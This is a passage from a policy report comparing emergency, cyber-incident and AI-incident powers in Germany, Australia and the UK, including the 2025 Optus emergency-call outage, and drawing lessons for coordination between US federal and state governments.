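Germany's cyber agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), can help a state that asks. But the constitution, known as the Basic Law, treats such help as exceptional, so the BSI cannot permanently take over a state's cyber defence. Federal politicians have proposed amending the Basic Law to give the agency a lasting role in the states. The change would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers and does not appear to have passed.

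Since December 2025, about 30,000 German companies have had to report serious cyber incidents to the BSI, with a first notice due within 24 hours. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful AI models report serious incidents to the European Commission instead. The act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a much lower threshold than SB 53's. Under a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, a developer should report such a disruption within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, within five, even if the breach hurts nobody.

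Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to make a developer restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. A German state has no such power, though its police can order whoever is causing a danger to stop. The developer must notify national authorities only "as appropriate", and a district like Anhalt-Bitterfeld is two levels of government below them.

### Australia and the Optus failure

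Australia's states and territories run fire, ambulance and police services, and their leaders or ministers declare emergencies. The federal government had no general law for declaring one until the National Emergency Declaration Act of 2020, which followed the bushfires of the previous summer. Under the Act, the Governor-General declares an emergency on the prime minister's advice. The prime minister must expect "nationally significant harm" and must consult the affected states unless they have already asked for the declaration or there is no time.

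A declaration mainly lets federal ministers cut paperwork and use powers they already have, and does not put them in charge of a state's response. The first declaration, in March 2022, covered floods in New South Wales. Prime Minister Scott Morrison had wanted to include Queensland, but its premier objected that the worst was over, so Morrison left the state out.

Australia's powers over companies come from a different law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. It lets the home affairs minister authorise orders to an operator that is unwilling or unable to deal with a serious incident. For a cyber incident, the country's signals intelligence agency can also work directly on the operator's systems if the prime minister and defence minister agree. The act covers important data storage and processing businesses, so the minister might be able to act against an Australian data centre running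 a dangerous model, but would have no power over one in Texas.

In Australia, operators must report within 12 hours any cyber incident that seriously disrupts an essential service. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, a post created in 2023, leads the federal response to major cyber incidents and works with the states. Federal regulators can make only limited use of what a company tells the coordinator, which should ease its legal concerns about sharing information. The federal crisis framework names a lead minister for each type of hazard, including cyber incidents, but does not appear to treat AI as a separate type.

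Early on September 18, 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, made a mistake while upgrading a firewall. For about 14 hours, many calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed, mostly in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. Ordinary calls still worked. A review for the company later counted 455 failed emergency calls, and authorities linked at least two deaths to the outage.

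Optus's alarms did not reveal the problem because ordinary calls were getting through. Customers rang its call centre to report it, but staff did not pass the warnings on. The company then emailed the federal communications department at the wrong address, and its first notice greatly understated the number of calls. South Australia's premier, whose government runs the state's ambulances, complained that Optus had told the media about the deaths before it told him.

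After an Optus outage in 2023, a review recommended appointing a custodian to oversee the whole emergency call system. Federal ministers accepted the recommendation in 2024, but Parliament did not give the custodian legal powers until October 2025, after people had died. Phone companies must now tell emergency services about such outages as they happen.

The September 18 failure in Australia did not involve AI, but a faulty AI dispatch product could fail in the same way. The company would answer to a federal regulator, while state ambulance crews would be the ones not receiving calls. The cyber coordinator might not be called in, because there would have been no attack. A better crisis framework would not have helped Australia much on September 18, because no government knew about the failure for most of the day.

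### The United Kingdom: emergencies shared, AI in London

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, local councils, police forces, hospitals and fire services must plan for emergencies together. Scottish and Welsh ministers set the detailed rules for most of the devolved bodies in their countries, and Northern Ireland has its own framework. All three governments run their own health services, but only Scotland and Northern Ireland control their police.

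Only the UK government can use the act's emergency powers. Ministers can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including ordering a company to switch off a model. Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30. Ministers must consult the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish government if the regulations affect its territory, unless the matter is too urgent.

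The UK's definition of an emergency suits AI incidents better than the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster. It includes a threat of serious damage to human welfare from disruption to health services, communications or the supply of money. An AI model that corrupted hospital records could therefore create an emergency without causing a fire or flood. But no government appears to have used the powers tied to this definition since 2004. In the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health laws instead, and the UK's four governments set different lockdown rules.

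When the UK Parliament created the devolved governments, it kept most of the powers needed to regulate an AI developer, including telecommunications, internet services, data protection, product safety and national security. The list of subjects it kept does not mention AI by name. The Scottish government could tell its hospitals to stop using an AI product, but it would struggle to regulate the company that made it.

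The UK has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Operators of essential services must report serious cyber incidents to their regulators within 72 hours. Scottish hospitals report to Scottish ministers, so some reports reach a devolved government directly. In November 2025 the UK government proposed also requiring an initial notice within 24 hours and creating a power to direct regulated companies for national security reasons. The rules would cover an AI developer only if it also ran a regulated service, such as a large data centre.

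### What Washington could borrow

The clearest feature of these countries' systems is that the two levels of government have a place to meet before an emergency. Australia's prime minister and state leaders sit in a National Cabinet. Germany's state interior ministers meet regularly, with the federal minister attending, and a joint centre in Bonn has shared information on disasters between the two levels since 2002. In September 2023, Germany's federal government and most of the states practised together for a cyberattack on government offices. The UK's prime minister and the heads of the devolved governments sit on a council together. The nearest American equivalent, the Council of Governors, has ten members and deals largely with the National Guard.

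These bodies would be hard for the United States to copy. Germany's interior ministers normally need unanimity, and 50 governors would agree even less often than 16 ministers. Consultation can also be brief, as it was for the premiers in 2022. But a smaller American council, perhaps starting with the states that collect AI incident reports, would at least give governors and federal officials a reason to get to know each other.

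American states have advantages in other respects. Illinois's emergency agency will receive incident reports directly from AI developers, which no province, German state or devolved government can expect. California's courts can give orders to OpenAI, and British Columbia has had to go to those courts. All four countries depend heavily on models that American companies build and run, so the first official to learn of an incident that threatens Hamburg or Adelaide could well be in Sacramento, with no instructions to alert either city.

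| | Who declares an emergency | Who may direct a private technology company | Who receives AI or cyber reports | How the levels coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Provinces; the federal cabinet for a national emergency | Provinces within their borders; the cabinet in a national emergency | The federal cyber centre, mostly voluntarily; the RCMP under guidelines proposed in Bill C-34 | Duty to consult provinces; regular ministers' meetings; formal requests for help |
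| Germany | Usually districts and cities | State police against an immediate danger; the European Commission for the most powerful models | The BSI for cyber incidents; the European Commission for serious AI incidents | Mutual assistance under Article 35; joint information centre; interior ministers' conference |
| Australia | States and territories; the Governor-General for a national emergency | The home affairs minister, for critical infrastructure | The federal signals intelligence agency for cyber incidents; no general duty for AI | Duty to consult states, with exceptions; National Cabinet; cyber coordinator |
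| United Kingdom | The UK government, for emergency powers | UK ministers, through emergency regulations | Sector regulators for cyber incidents, including some devolved ministers; no general duty for AI | Duty to consult devolved governments unless urgent; council of government heads; local planning forums |
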